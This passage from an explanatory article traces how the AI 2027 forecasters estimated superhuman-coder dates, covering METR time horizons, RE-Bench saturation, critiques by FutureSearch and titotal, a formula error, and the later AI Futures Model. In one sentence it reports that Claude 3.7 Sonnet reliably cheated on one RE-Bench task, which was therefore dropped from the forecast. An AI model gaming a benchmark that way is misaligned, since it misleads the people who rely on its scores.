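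With each input at its median, the speedups cut the time to SC by about 40% for Jurkovic and 48% for Lifland. At a constant doubling pace, Jurkovic's estimate starts at 45 months. The allowance for cost and speed raises it to 49, and the speedups reduce it to about 29. After the subtraction for unreleased models, SC arrives around July 2027, or around October 2026 if each doubling takes less time than the last. The same calculation for Lifland gives about June 2028 at a constant pace and November 2026 with shortening doublings.

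These are rough single paths, but they show why two forecasters who disagreed widely about the required horizon got similar dates from the full simulation. Lifland's median was August 2027, and Jurkovic's was also in 2027. Lifland's most likely year was 2026, earlier than the scenario's.

### RE-Bench and the forecast of its saturation

Lifland put more weight on the benchmarks and gaps model, which estimated each difference between METR's tasks and real work separately. His horizon model accounted for all of these differences with a single number, the 10-year requirement.

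It begins with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, each designed to take an expert about eight hours. One is to make a training script run faster without changing what it does. Others are to repair a language model with scrambled internals and to turn the small model GPT-2 into a good chatbot. METR built RE-Bench to resemble the engineering work at AI companies. Its scores are continuous, so a system can do much better than a typical person.

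Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks. They left out one in which an AI could do well by luck and one on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI score was about 0.6, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached by keeping the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as an average score of 1.5 at no more than human cost. A score of 1.5 would beat about 95% of human attempts, and they estimated that the best human would average roughly that.

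Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when AI would reach a score of 1.5 by fitting a logistic curve to the record scores over time. A logistic curve rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. When scores are still rising, it is hard to tell from the data where they will level off, so they assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The curve reached 1.5 during 2026, and moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by about half a year.

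*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), published two months earlier, had predicted slower progress, with a score of 0.73 by January 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic thought this forecast was too conservative because of the data it used. But they thought their own curve was slightly too fast, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025.

The simulation took the saturation date from an interval that each forecaster had chosen, not directly from the fitted curve, as titotal found in the code. Jurkovic's interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland and the FutureSearch forecasters used September 2025 to January 2031, which allows for delays of years that the curve makes very unlikely. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed these estimates, but the first step of the model still depended mainly on the forecasters' judgement about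 the benchmark.

AI has since improved greatly on these tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's records, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 3% and Claude Opus 4.6 a rate of 97%. Success means reaching a threshold that METR set at the average score of people who worked for about eight hours. But the forecast concerned a score of 1.5, far above that average, and these success rates cannot show whether any system has reached it.

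### The gaps after RE-Bench

An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still be some way from SC. The benchmark's tasks are self-contained, involve little code, and let the system check its score as it works. Lifland and Jurkovic expected such an AI to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, though it could sometimes do several hours of work with little help. They described further milestones, each strictly harder than the one before, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate separated them. Two FutureSearch forecasters gave a combined estimate for each gap.

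| Gap | What AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Software projects that take people about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) |
| Codebase complexity | The same in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) |
| Missing feedback | The same from a vague description, with no tests provided | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 18.3 (1.7 to 58) |
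| Parallel projects | Several projects whose code must work together | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Specialisation | The actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) |
| Cost and speed | The same with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) |
| Unknowns | Anything else that SC requires | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) |

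For the time-horizon gap, the model repeats the doubling calculation with different inputs. Lifland guessed that an AI that saturates RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours, measured against top experts. The interval for the horizon needed to reach the milestone runs from 8 to 1,000 hours, with a geometric mean of about 90. Going from two and a half hours to 90 takes about five doublings. The middle of the forecasters' range for the doubling time at that stage is three months, so five doublings would take 15 months, close to the simulated medians of 18 and 16.

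The estimate for large codebases also drew on METR's tasks, where the amount of code grows roughly in proportion to the time a task takes. Lifland treated the increase in code as two further doublings, or about six months. He then halved that time because he thought AI would learn to handle larger codebases sooner if the tasks became no harder in other ways.

The effect of missing feedback was harder to estimate. Jurkovic guessed that letting an AI keep the best of several scored attempts was worth four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench. He also guessed that this was about a third of the whole advantage of having feedback, which was therefore worth 12 to 24 months. He expected AI to have covered about half of this by the time it could manage very long projects, and he thought training on easily checked tasks might carry over to vaguer ones, which brought his median down to three months.

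Jurkovic also compared METR's tidier tasks with its "messier" ones, which have features such as unclear feedback. The best success rate on messy tasks lagged the best rate on tidier ones by about 15 months for tasks under an hour and about seven months for longer tasks. Both lags are longer than his median but well within his interval. Lifland multiplied three rough ranges of his own with help from OpenAI's o3-mini, and accepted the result, 0.8 to 45 months, because it seemed about right.

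Lifland and Jurkovic thought an AI at this stage could handle parallel projects with little difficulty. They estimated a small specialisation gap because companies can usually adapt a model quickly to a particular kind of work.

The evidence on cost was better. The research group Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. On RE-Bench itself, Lifland estimated a tenfold fall in four months, although he thought the two models he had compared were an unusual case. From these trends he judged that a thirtyfold fall might take 4 to 18 months, then widened the range to between about one month and four years.

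The final gap allows for requirements that nobody had thought of. It is not based on any measurement, and FutureSearch estimated it at more than a year.

### Adding up the gaps

The medians in the table add up to about 42 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The median of the simulated totals is somewhat higher than these sums, because each distribution has a long tail of large values. The program also drew the gaps with a positive correlation, so if one was hard to cross, the others tended to be too. This widens the range of totals, since a quickly crossed gap is less likely to offset a slow one.

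The AI speedups then shorten the total as in the horizon model. Lifland and Jurkovic expected that when AI saturated RE-Bench, algorithmic progress would be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024. The multiplier rises from there to its value at SC. With a starting speedup of 17%, the geometric mean of that range, Lifland's 42 months become about 22 calendar months and Jurkovic's 33 become about 19. The model places SC that long after saturation, minus the 1.2 months for unreleased models.

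The model also includes two possible slowdowns. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that compute would grow half as fast from 2029, because companies could not keep increasing their investment at the same rate. They made a similar assumption about the number of human researchers from about 2028. These slowdowns delay SC only in simulations where it has not arrived before they begin.

These are the medians and 80% intervals for SC that the two models produced in April 2025.

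| Forecaster | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | October 2027 (2025 to 2044) |
| FutureSearch | No forecast | January 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |

### How much of the forecast was data

The most reliable inputs were the 15-minute starting horizon, the past doubling times, the RE-Bench scores, and the cost and speed of existing models. Forecasters still had to decide how to use them. For example, METR's data could support a doubling time of either 7 or 3.5 months, and the choice changes the predicted date by years.

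The models relied on judgement for the required horizon, the probabilities for the shape of growth, the 10% rule, the saturation dates, most of the gaps and the progress multiplier for SC, which came from the guesses behind the takeoff forecast. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer to the supplement, saying that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement and that they saw no way to avoid this with so little evidence.

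AI Futures Project called it "nice and convenient" that its other methods also peaked in 2027. The agreement between the two April models is weaker support than agreement between independent models would be. Both use METR's trend, the same probabilities for superexponential growth, and the same formula for AI speedups with the same multipliers at SC, so a mistake in any of these would move both dates in the same direction.

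Each forecaster's overall judgement was roughly a year later than their benchmarks-and-gaps result. The forecasters made this final adjustment to account for factors such as geopolitics and the economy, and they published no calculation for it.

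## What did critics find in the first models, and what did the authors change?

FutureSearch, whose forecasters had worked on the April dates, was the first to disagree with them. It put its own inputs into the benchmarks-and-gaps model and got a median of January 2032 for the superhuman coder (SC), then moved it to November 2033 to allow for factors outside the model. Peter Johnson suggested improvements that led Lifland to revise both models in May 2025. In June, titotal published a much more hostile critique of both the equations and the inputs. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time and at length in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They paid Johnson and titotal $500 each for pointing out mistakes.

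### FutureSearch's larger gaps

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch endorsed the benchmarks-and-gaps method and roughly accepted its forecast for RE-Bench, but his team expected more work to remain after that than Lifland and Jurkovic did. Its estimates exceeded the average of their medians by 14 months for missing feedback, 10 for unknowns, 8 for large codebases and 7 for cost and speed, measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

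The biggest disagreement was over feedback, the signals developers use to train AI systems, such as passing tests or the approval of human raters. Schwarz argued that if a project takes a person six months, it may take people about as long to produce training examples of such projects or to check an AI's attempt at one. FutureSearch also pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench consulted the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and that much of the agents' success came from small adjustments that depend on a score.

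FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines in a 500,000-line program was a different kind of task from making a small change, so a trend in lines of code might not extend that far. Developers might need synthetic examples of good large changes, which could be slow to produce. FutureSearch also expected the price of AI output to fall about tenfold a year, not fiftyfold. It thought the most likely unforeseen difficulty was coordination, because even on a well-defined project, a team of agents must decide which approach to try first, which agent does each part and how to fit the parts together.

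These disagreements are about inputs, and they show that the method constrains the answer very little when nobody has measured the gaps. However, FutureSearch's estimate for cost and speed has held up better than Lifland's. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note that Lifland had reasoned about speed and cost when he should have reasoned about speed and the number of copies. He assumed that making an agent 30 times faster is equivalent to having 900 times as many agents, so 30 times as many agents, each 30 times faster, amount to a 27,000-fold increase in labour. His price trends would then have given a gap of about 9 or 22 months, depending on the data, instead of 6.9. FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months is between those two figures.

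### The May 2025 revision

The revision moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the benchmarks-and-gaps model's median from December 2028 to March 2030. In an appendix to his forecast with Jurkovic, Lifland credits Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of the changes and gives the effect of each in months.

| Change | Time horizon | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
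| Diminishing returns to software research | +13 | +8 |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of growth in human labour | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of growth in compute | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how quickly doubling times shrink | +1 | +1 |
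| Change in the median | +18 | +15 |

The individual changes don't add up to the totals because Lifland measured each one in a separate run of 5,000 simulations, and the results are only accurate to a month or two.

The largest change added diminishing returns to research, which the April version had omitted. In that version, a company whose AI doubled the pace of research made progress twice as fast for as long as that pace lasted. In the May version, each doubling of all the research done so far brings the same amount of progress. A company that has done 10 years' worth of research needs another 10 years' worth for the next gain, then 20 for the one after. Faster research still helps, but by less than in the April version, because each gain takes more research than the last.

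The second change lowered the probability that growth is already superexponential from 45% to 25%, and added a chance that it becomes superexponential later, which rises as the horizon gets longer. The most likely year for the superhuman coder moved less than the median. It went from 2026 to 2027 in the horizon model, while in the other model 2027 and 2028 became about equally likely.

### The case for the superexponential curve

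titotal's main target was the rule that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, which makes the horizon infinite within a few years. titotal thought that such an unusual curve needed strong support, and found the arguments for it weak.

One of Lifland and Jurkovic's arguments for superexponential growth was actually evidence against it. They had written that such growth was more likely because AI companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them, with a delay of perhaps seven months for GPT-4 and one month for Grok 3. But if two models come out 12 months apart, the first after a seven-month delay and the second after a one-month delay, the companies finished them 18 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland withdrew the argument.

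Another argument was the faster growth in METR's data since 2024. titotal answered that this might be a one-off gain from training models to act as agents, or a move to a faster but steady pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the recent data were weak evidence and said they relied more on conceptual arguments.

The main conceptual argument is that longer tasks require fewer new skills per doubling. titotal doubted this because an amateur can often finish a one-week job by following tutorials, while a one-year job usually takes someone with experience. titotal especially doubted it for AI, since there are far fewer examples of long projects to train on. In December Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that short tasks depend on many separate pieces of specialist knowledge, whereas long ones repeatedly use the same few skills: planning, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes.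 An AI that improves at these skills should improve at all long tasks. This is plausible, but they had no measurements to support it.

Lifland tested the 10% rule against his own intuitions. He estimated how hard various increases in the horizon would be before working out what his answers implied. His estimates for going from one hour to four hours and from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last. His estimates for going from one week to four weeks and from one year to four years implied about 30%. By his estimates, the April curve accelerated too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. He tried other formulas, found none that was comparably simple and fitted better, and kept the curve.

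### Infinite horizons

titotal also found it unreasonable to expect that a superhuman AI would have an infinite time horizon, since, read literally, this refers to a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that a horizon compares an AI with people. An AI has an infinite 80% horizon if it succeeds on at least 80% of the tasks that people can do, however long those tasks are.

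To show how this might happen, they imagined human coders who work 100 times faster than normal, and so can make 100 attempts in the time an ordinary coder makes one. If each attempt had only a 2% chance of success, the attempts were independent, and the coder could recognise a success, at least one attempt would succeed 87% of the time. From thought experiments like this, they concluded that superexponential growth had too little weight in the April model, even though their overall dates had become later.

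Their argument supports superexponential growth at some point before an AI of that kind arrives, but it does not show that the acceleration had already begun at 15 minutes. So titotal's objection to the particular curve is stronger than the objection to superexponential growth in general.

The same is true of the complaint that the starting horizon hardly matters. In December Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. One millisecond is about 20 doublings below 15 minutes. Extending the April rule back to that level gives a doubling time of about three years instead of 4.5 months, and the horizon would become infinite about 26 years later. The result is sensible, but the user has to make the adjustment by hand.

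The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025), agreed that the model breaks at tiny horizons but thought this unimportant, since the forecast always started from 15 minutes. This is a fair defence of the starting point, but it does not address the other end of the curve, where the required horizon also hardly affects the date.

### The fit to the past and the interpolation error

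titotal also ran the April model backwards from 2025, to see whether it would have described the years already past. With Jurkovic's median inputs, AI progress in early 2025 came out 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI assistance had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The backward calculation also gave progress multipliers below 1, as if the AI of 2022 had been slowing researchers down.

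titotal blamed an equation that nobody had justified. When Lifland and Kokotajlo looked into it, they found that the code did not do what Lifland had intended. For the point halfway between the starting multiplier of about 1.1 and Lifland's 8.5 at SC, the code took the geometric mean of the two numbers:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to subtract 1 from each number first, so that the calculation used only the extra speed that AI provides, and then add the 1 back:

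1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

He thought that doubling a small speedup, for example from 10% to 20%, should be about as hard as doubling a large one, for example from 100% to 200%. With the intended formula, the multiplier also stays above 1 when the calculation runs backwards, because the speedup shrinks towards zero.

Overall AI progress at the halfway point should therefore have been about 1.4 times as fast as in 2024, not twice as fast. With Lifland's median inputs, the intended formula shortens the total wait for SC by 35% instead of 48%. If the horizon doubles at a constant pace and SC is 77 months of ordinary progress away, the error makes the predicted date about ten months too early. If each doubling takes less time than the last, SC is 41 months of ordinary progress away and the error makes the date about five months too early.

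In the full simulation of the horizon model, correcting the error moved the median by about nine months. Together with the May changes, this brought Lifland's median to November 2029, 27 months later than in April. The chance of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the corrected formula against the past by collecting six people's estimates, including their own, of how much earlier AI models had sped up research. The formula fitted these estimates reasonably well. The superexponential path also came closer to METR's past horizons, but the constant-pace path fitted the earliest ones worse. They admitted the better fit was largely luck, since they had not run the check before publishing.

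They also argued that forecasters should not require a close fit to past data, because METR's trend combines three sets of tasks with different properties, and a forecaster who believes that progress has recently sped up will naturally choose a curve that misses the older points. Both arguments are reasonable. But running the model backwards exposed a nine-month error that the forecasters and their reviewers had missed, so it is worth doing before publication.

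### RE-Bench and the published graph

The benchmarks-and-gaps model had a different weakness. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores, and the result depended on their assumed ceiling of 2.0. The simulation did not use this curve directly. When titotal let a fitting program choose the ceiling, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the required score of 1.5.

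Lifland and Kokotajlo defended setting the ceiling by judgement, because they had based it on METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores and on the results of human experts. This seems right, since the best tenth of human attempts scored above about 1.2, and a curve that levels off near 0.6 fits the AI scores but is inconsistent with those human results.

The authors largely accepted titotal's broader complaint that the RE-Bench stage served no purpose. They blamed a lack of time and left the stage out of their next model. They also conceded that they had joined the stages badly. The median doubling time fell from 4.5 to three months once AI saturated RE-Bench, even in simulations that were supposed to have a constant doubling time. They thought this made little difference. With the median inputs, keeping the doubling time at 4.5 months would add about eight months of ordinary progress,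 or roughly four calendar months after accounting for AI speedups.

The graph that did most to publicise the forecast appeared on the AI 2027 website and showed the time horizon rising steeply until SC arrives in March 2027. It did not come from either forecasting model. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, whereas the models used 10%. The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions with newer AI models added and presented the new points as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo warned that it was far too early to tell.

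Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent the model. In December he and Kokotajlo reported another error in it. The code had applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon instead of doublings of the horizon itself. The resulting curve was at the edge of the range of simulations that reach SC in March 2027, and it showed longer horizons in 2025 than most of those simulations did. They apologised and published a corrected version.

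They also argued that the mistake had made their case look weaker than it was. The model's typical path to March 2027 was lower in 2025 than the published curve, so a new AI system that landed on the curve was ahead of the model. This is correct, but they acknowledged that it was minor evidence, mostly about how fast the horizon was doubling. It could not show whether each doubling was taking less time than the last, which was the point in dispute.

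### What the criticisms do to the forecast

METR's trend was based on only 11 AI models at the time, and many curves can fit so few points. titotal drew six such curves, without endorsing any, and calculated when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland had required.

| Assumption about the time horizon | Reaches 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Reaches 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
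| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI speedups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-term trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this exercise and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog. It most weakens the claim that METR's data supported 2027 in particular. Someone who already expected each doubling to take about 10% less time than the last would get dates close to Lifland and Kokotajlo's, but the data gave little reason to prefer that curve to a slower one. Almost half of Lifland's April simulations used that curve, so the horizon model's result came largely from that assumption.

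The other criticisms do not undermine the general method. The interpolation error invalidated the April dates, but Lifland could correct it without changing the approach. FutureSearch's gaps and titotal's slower curves widen the range of plausible dates, mainly by adding later ones. Mowshowitz noted that greater uncertainty also allows for faster progress, and concluded that the critique changed only how likely each date is, not the basic picture. Still, a fall in probability from 55% to 30% is a large change for anyone deciding whether to prepare for 2027.

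Some doubts are hard to express in a model of this kind. In a comment on the December reply, an AI safety researcher put the chance that superintelligence will require at least one more technological breakthrough at over 50%. Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come by extrapolating a trend in time horizons. If SC also requires one, the models' intervals are too narrow even with every error fixed.

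### Is a rough model better than none?

titotal objected most to people making life decisions on the strength of the forecast. In physics, titotal wrote, a model needs a strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it, and this one had neither. The critique offered no alternative model and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that people cannot avoid making assumptions about when advanced AI will arrive. Someone who starts law school, for example, is betting several years and a lot of money that lawyers will still be in demand afterwards. Ignoring AI because the forecasts are speculative has the same practical effect as assuming it is far away. They preferred an explicit model, adjusted by judgement, to judgement alone.

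*The practical value of flawed models*, a response on the forum LessWrong, took a similar position while accepting titotal's technical points. Its author had distrusted the superexponential curve and set its probability to almost zero when trying out the code. But the people who had changed their plans because of AI 2027 seemed mostly to have taken modest precautions, such as saving more or putting off a PhD, and the author thought these were sensible even if advanced AI was decades away. The argument is weaker for government policy, where the author conceded that acting too early might do more harm than acting too late.

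A rough model is useful if readers can see its guesses. Because Lifland and Jurkovic published their code, an outsider could run it backwards and find a symptom of the nine-month error, which nobody could have done with an unexplained hunch. But a simulation looks more rigorous than a hunch even when its most important inputs are also hunches, and the April supplement did not warn readers of this clearly enough.

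Lifland had not fully accepted the models' dates. His overall judgement in April was 2030, which is much closer to the corrected horizon model's median of November 2029 than to the August 2027 the model first produced.

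## Why did the new model of December 2025 push the date back?

On 30 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both April models with the AI Futures Model, which covers the whole path from present-day AI to superintelligence. In the new model, with every input at Lifland's median, the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in December 2031. The same calculation had given January 2027 in the April time-horizon model, with each doubling of the horizon taking less time than the last. The largest reason for the later date was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all of the coding.

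### The Automated Coder

The new model's main milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). Under the AI Futures Project's definition, an AI is an AC if a present-day AI company that replaced all of its human coders with the AI, and spent 5% of its compute running it, would progress as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI.

At a company with 200 engineers, an AC using 5% of the chips has to match those 200 people working without AI tools. An SC has to do at least 900 times as much with the same share of the chips.

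The forecasters said little about why they switched to AC, except that it requires less efficiency and seemed a more appropriate milestone. One advantage of AC is that it marks the point at which a company could do without human programmers, whereas the two factors of 30 in SC's definition are arbitrary. In Lifland's version of the model, AC arrives in late 2030, about a year before SC. Comparing an SC date from April with an AC date from December therefore makes the delay look about a year shorter than it was.

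### How the model gets to a date

The model measures AI progress by effective compute, the amount of training compute a company would need to build an equally capable AI with today's methods. Effective compute is the product of actual training compute and software efficiency. If a company trains with ten times as much compute and its software becomes five times as efficient, its effective compute grows 50-fold.

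The new model uses the time horizon only to set the level of effective compute at which AC arrives. The forecasters first simulate progress with human researchers alone to find how much effective compute corresponds to each horizon on METR's trend. They then extend that relationship until the horizon is long enough for AC. Lifland required an 80% horizon of 125 years of human work, up from 10 years for SC in April. Kokotajlo set a lower requirement for AC.

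The rest of the model calculates how long a company takes to reach that level. Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who led the original time-horizon paper, summarised the equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, and the share reaches 100% at the AC level. Until then, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. The model also gives extra coders diminishing returns by taking the square root of their number, so four times as many coders work only twice as fast.

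Coding labour then combines with the compute available for experiments:

X = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

X is the rate at which the company runs experiments, L is the speed of coding, K is experiment compute adjusted for diminishing returns, and a sets the weights of L and K. The forecasters' median for ρ is about −0.15. Because ρ is negative, X approaches a ceiling when L grows without limit and K stays the same, so unlimited coding cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

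Research effort, R, is X multiplied by research taste. Software efficiency, S, grows at the rate R/S^β, so the same effort brings a smaller percentage gain as software improves. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding, and the loop starts again.

In the forecasters' estimates for late 2025, AI speeds up software research much less than it speeds up coding. They thought AI tools were worth about as much to a leading company as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. The square root of 1.8 is 1.34, so coding goes 34% faster. Experiments still have to wait for chips, and Lifland's median estimate for the overall speedup in software research was only 10%.

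### Where the five years came from

The AI Futures Project compared the new model with the April horizon model, using Lifland's median inputs in both, and attributed the later predicted date for SC to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speedups from AI before SC | 2 years |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
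| Experiment compute included as an input to research | 1 year |

The smaller speedups have two causes. One is diminishing returns to software research, which the April version had left out. If AI permanently doubles research effort in the new model, software improves twice as fast at first, but its growth gradually slows towards the old rate. Software ends up ahead of where it would otherwise have been by a constant factor of 2^(1/β), which is 4 if β is 0.5.

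The other cause is that the new model predicts a smaller research speedup from AI systems between today's and SC. The interpolation error accounts for half of this difference. The other half comes from the April method itself, which would have been more optimistic than the new model even with correct code.

The year of delay attributed to compute and staff reflects limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. One commenter doubted that slower growth in these inputs would affect the trend much before AC, because extending a straight line over time had predicted progress in computer chips well. Another cited a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, which found that cumulative production predicted progress slightly better than time did. This slightly favours the forecasters' approach, but production and time usually rise together, so it is hard to tell from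 the data which predicts better.

Including experiment compute in the model probably pushes back the predicted date of the superhuman coder for two reasons. AI coders add less when they have to share a limited supply of chips, and a slowdown in chip supply now holds back software research as well as training.

### How much of the change was new evidence

The AI Futures Project wrote that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. The breakdown supports this for the model's output. Only 0.6 of the five years of delay clearly comes from new data, which showed that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly during 2025 than Lifland's April medians implied. That figure may be too high, since the comparison ignores the 50% horizon, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had done well. If the whole year attributed to compute and staff also counted as evidence, the total would be 1.6 years,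 less than a third of the delay.

Much of the modelling change came from correcting mistakes. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing the old horizon model had already moved its median from August 2027 to November 2029. The new model's median for SC is about five years later than the original one, so those fixes could account for 27 of the 60 months. The new model's median is less than three years later than the corrected one.

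The claim is harder to support for the forecasters' overall judgements. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, lists their medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI, which they use to mean roughly TED-AI). Lifland's median moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, because of the corrections and "downlift", evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down. It moved to 2035 in November, when he saw early results from the new model. Most of his change therefore still came from modelling.

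Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 in April to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. By November it was 2030, and he remarked that the progress he had observed seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. More than half of this shift had happened by August, months before the new model came out. But in December he wrote that he was mostly following the model over his own intuitions, so the model and his earlier observations both played a part.

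### The forecasters' own dates

Lifland's overall median for AC was mid-2032, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. He had added a year and a half to the model's estimate of late 2030, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes but also for possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment for unknown mistakes in April, and by December he thought it had been right.

For TED-AI, he instead set his median a year and a half earlier than the model's, at January 2035, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

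Kokotajlo kept the model's median for AC, which the AI Futures Project later gave as late 2029, but widened the range in both directions. He put the chance of very rapid change by the end of 2026 at about 9%, and the chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050 at about 6%. He felt intuitively that AC could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five.

He was less impressed by the recent acceleration in METR's trend. AI companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and he doubted that they could keep doing so once it took most of their training compute. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. But he had private information that pointed to earlier dates, and he expected to move his forecast somewhat earlier within a few months.

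The table compares the two forecasters' overall medians before and after the new model.

| Forecaster | Milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automation of coding | 2028 (SC) | Late 2029 (AC) |
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | Automation of coding | 2030 (SC) | Mid-2032 (AC) |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The coding medians seem to move less, partly because the later ones are for the easier milestone.

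Cruder methods gave similar dates. For example, the AI Futures Project noted that the leading AI companies' combined revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold each year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Both forecasters gave this extrapolation less weight than the model, since fast-growing companies nearly always slow down.

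### One parameter and two decades

The date of AC still depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Kwa found that changing this parameter could move AC from 2028 to 2049. In a test with the website's default settings, making each doubling only 1% easier than the last put AC in January 2040. Lengthening the current doubling time from Lifland's median of 5.5 months to 9.5 had almost the same effect. With Kokotajlo's settings, a steady exponential trend moved AC from 2029 to 2034. If the horizon kept doubling about every four months, as it recently had, the same kind of trend moved AC to 2030.

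A rough calculation shows how much the parameter matters. Going from a horizon of half an hour to Lifland's 125 years takes about 19 doublings. If the first takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all 19 take 48 months, compared with 104 months at a constant pace. The slower path takes even longer in calendar time, because these are months of progress at today's rate and the model assumes that compute and staff will grow more slowly in the 2030s.

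The most distant dates come from combining a steady trend with a very demanding requirement, and few people hold both assumptions. In the comments on the AI Futures Project announcement, a physicist argued for steady growth but thought that a horizon of about a month might be enough for SC. The physicist pointed out that a software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does only ten years of it, so a horizon of 125 years goes far beyond what one person could do. Going from half an hour to one month takes a little over eight doublings, or 46 months at a constant pace, which is almost the same as the 48 months with Lifland's requirement and shrinking doubling times.

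Kokotajlo agreed that a steady trend with a lower requirement was a reasonable view, and the model lets users choose it. He also agreed with Kwa that 125 years was "complete overkill" for automating enough coding to make experiments and research taste the bottleneck. The range from 2028 to 2049 therefore probably exaggerates the disagreement, since the trend and the requirement should change together. A user who changes only one can easily get a misleading date.

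Another commenter questioned the logic of using the horizon at all. Even if horizons shoot up to infinity once AI surpasses people at tasks of every length, they argued, that only describes how horizons relate to ability. It is no reason to think that AI will gain ability sooner or that coding requires less of it. Yet in the model, a steeper horizon curve lowers the effective compute needed for AC and brings the date forward. The forecasters replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that a system was an AC. That is reasonable for a system that has been tested, but nobody can test a horizon of 125 years, and the commenter's objection applies to the extrapolation.

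### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa's answer was to leave the time horizon out. In February 2026 he published METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note that took him about 15 hours. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and his has eight. It treats coding and research taste as a single kind of work and forecasts f, the share of all AI research tasks that AI can do:

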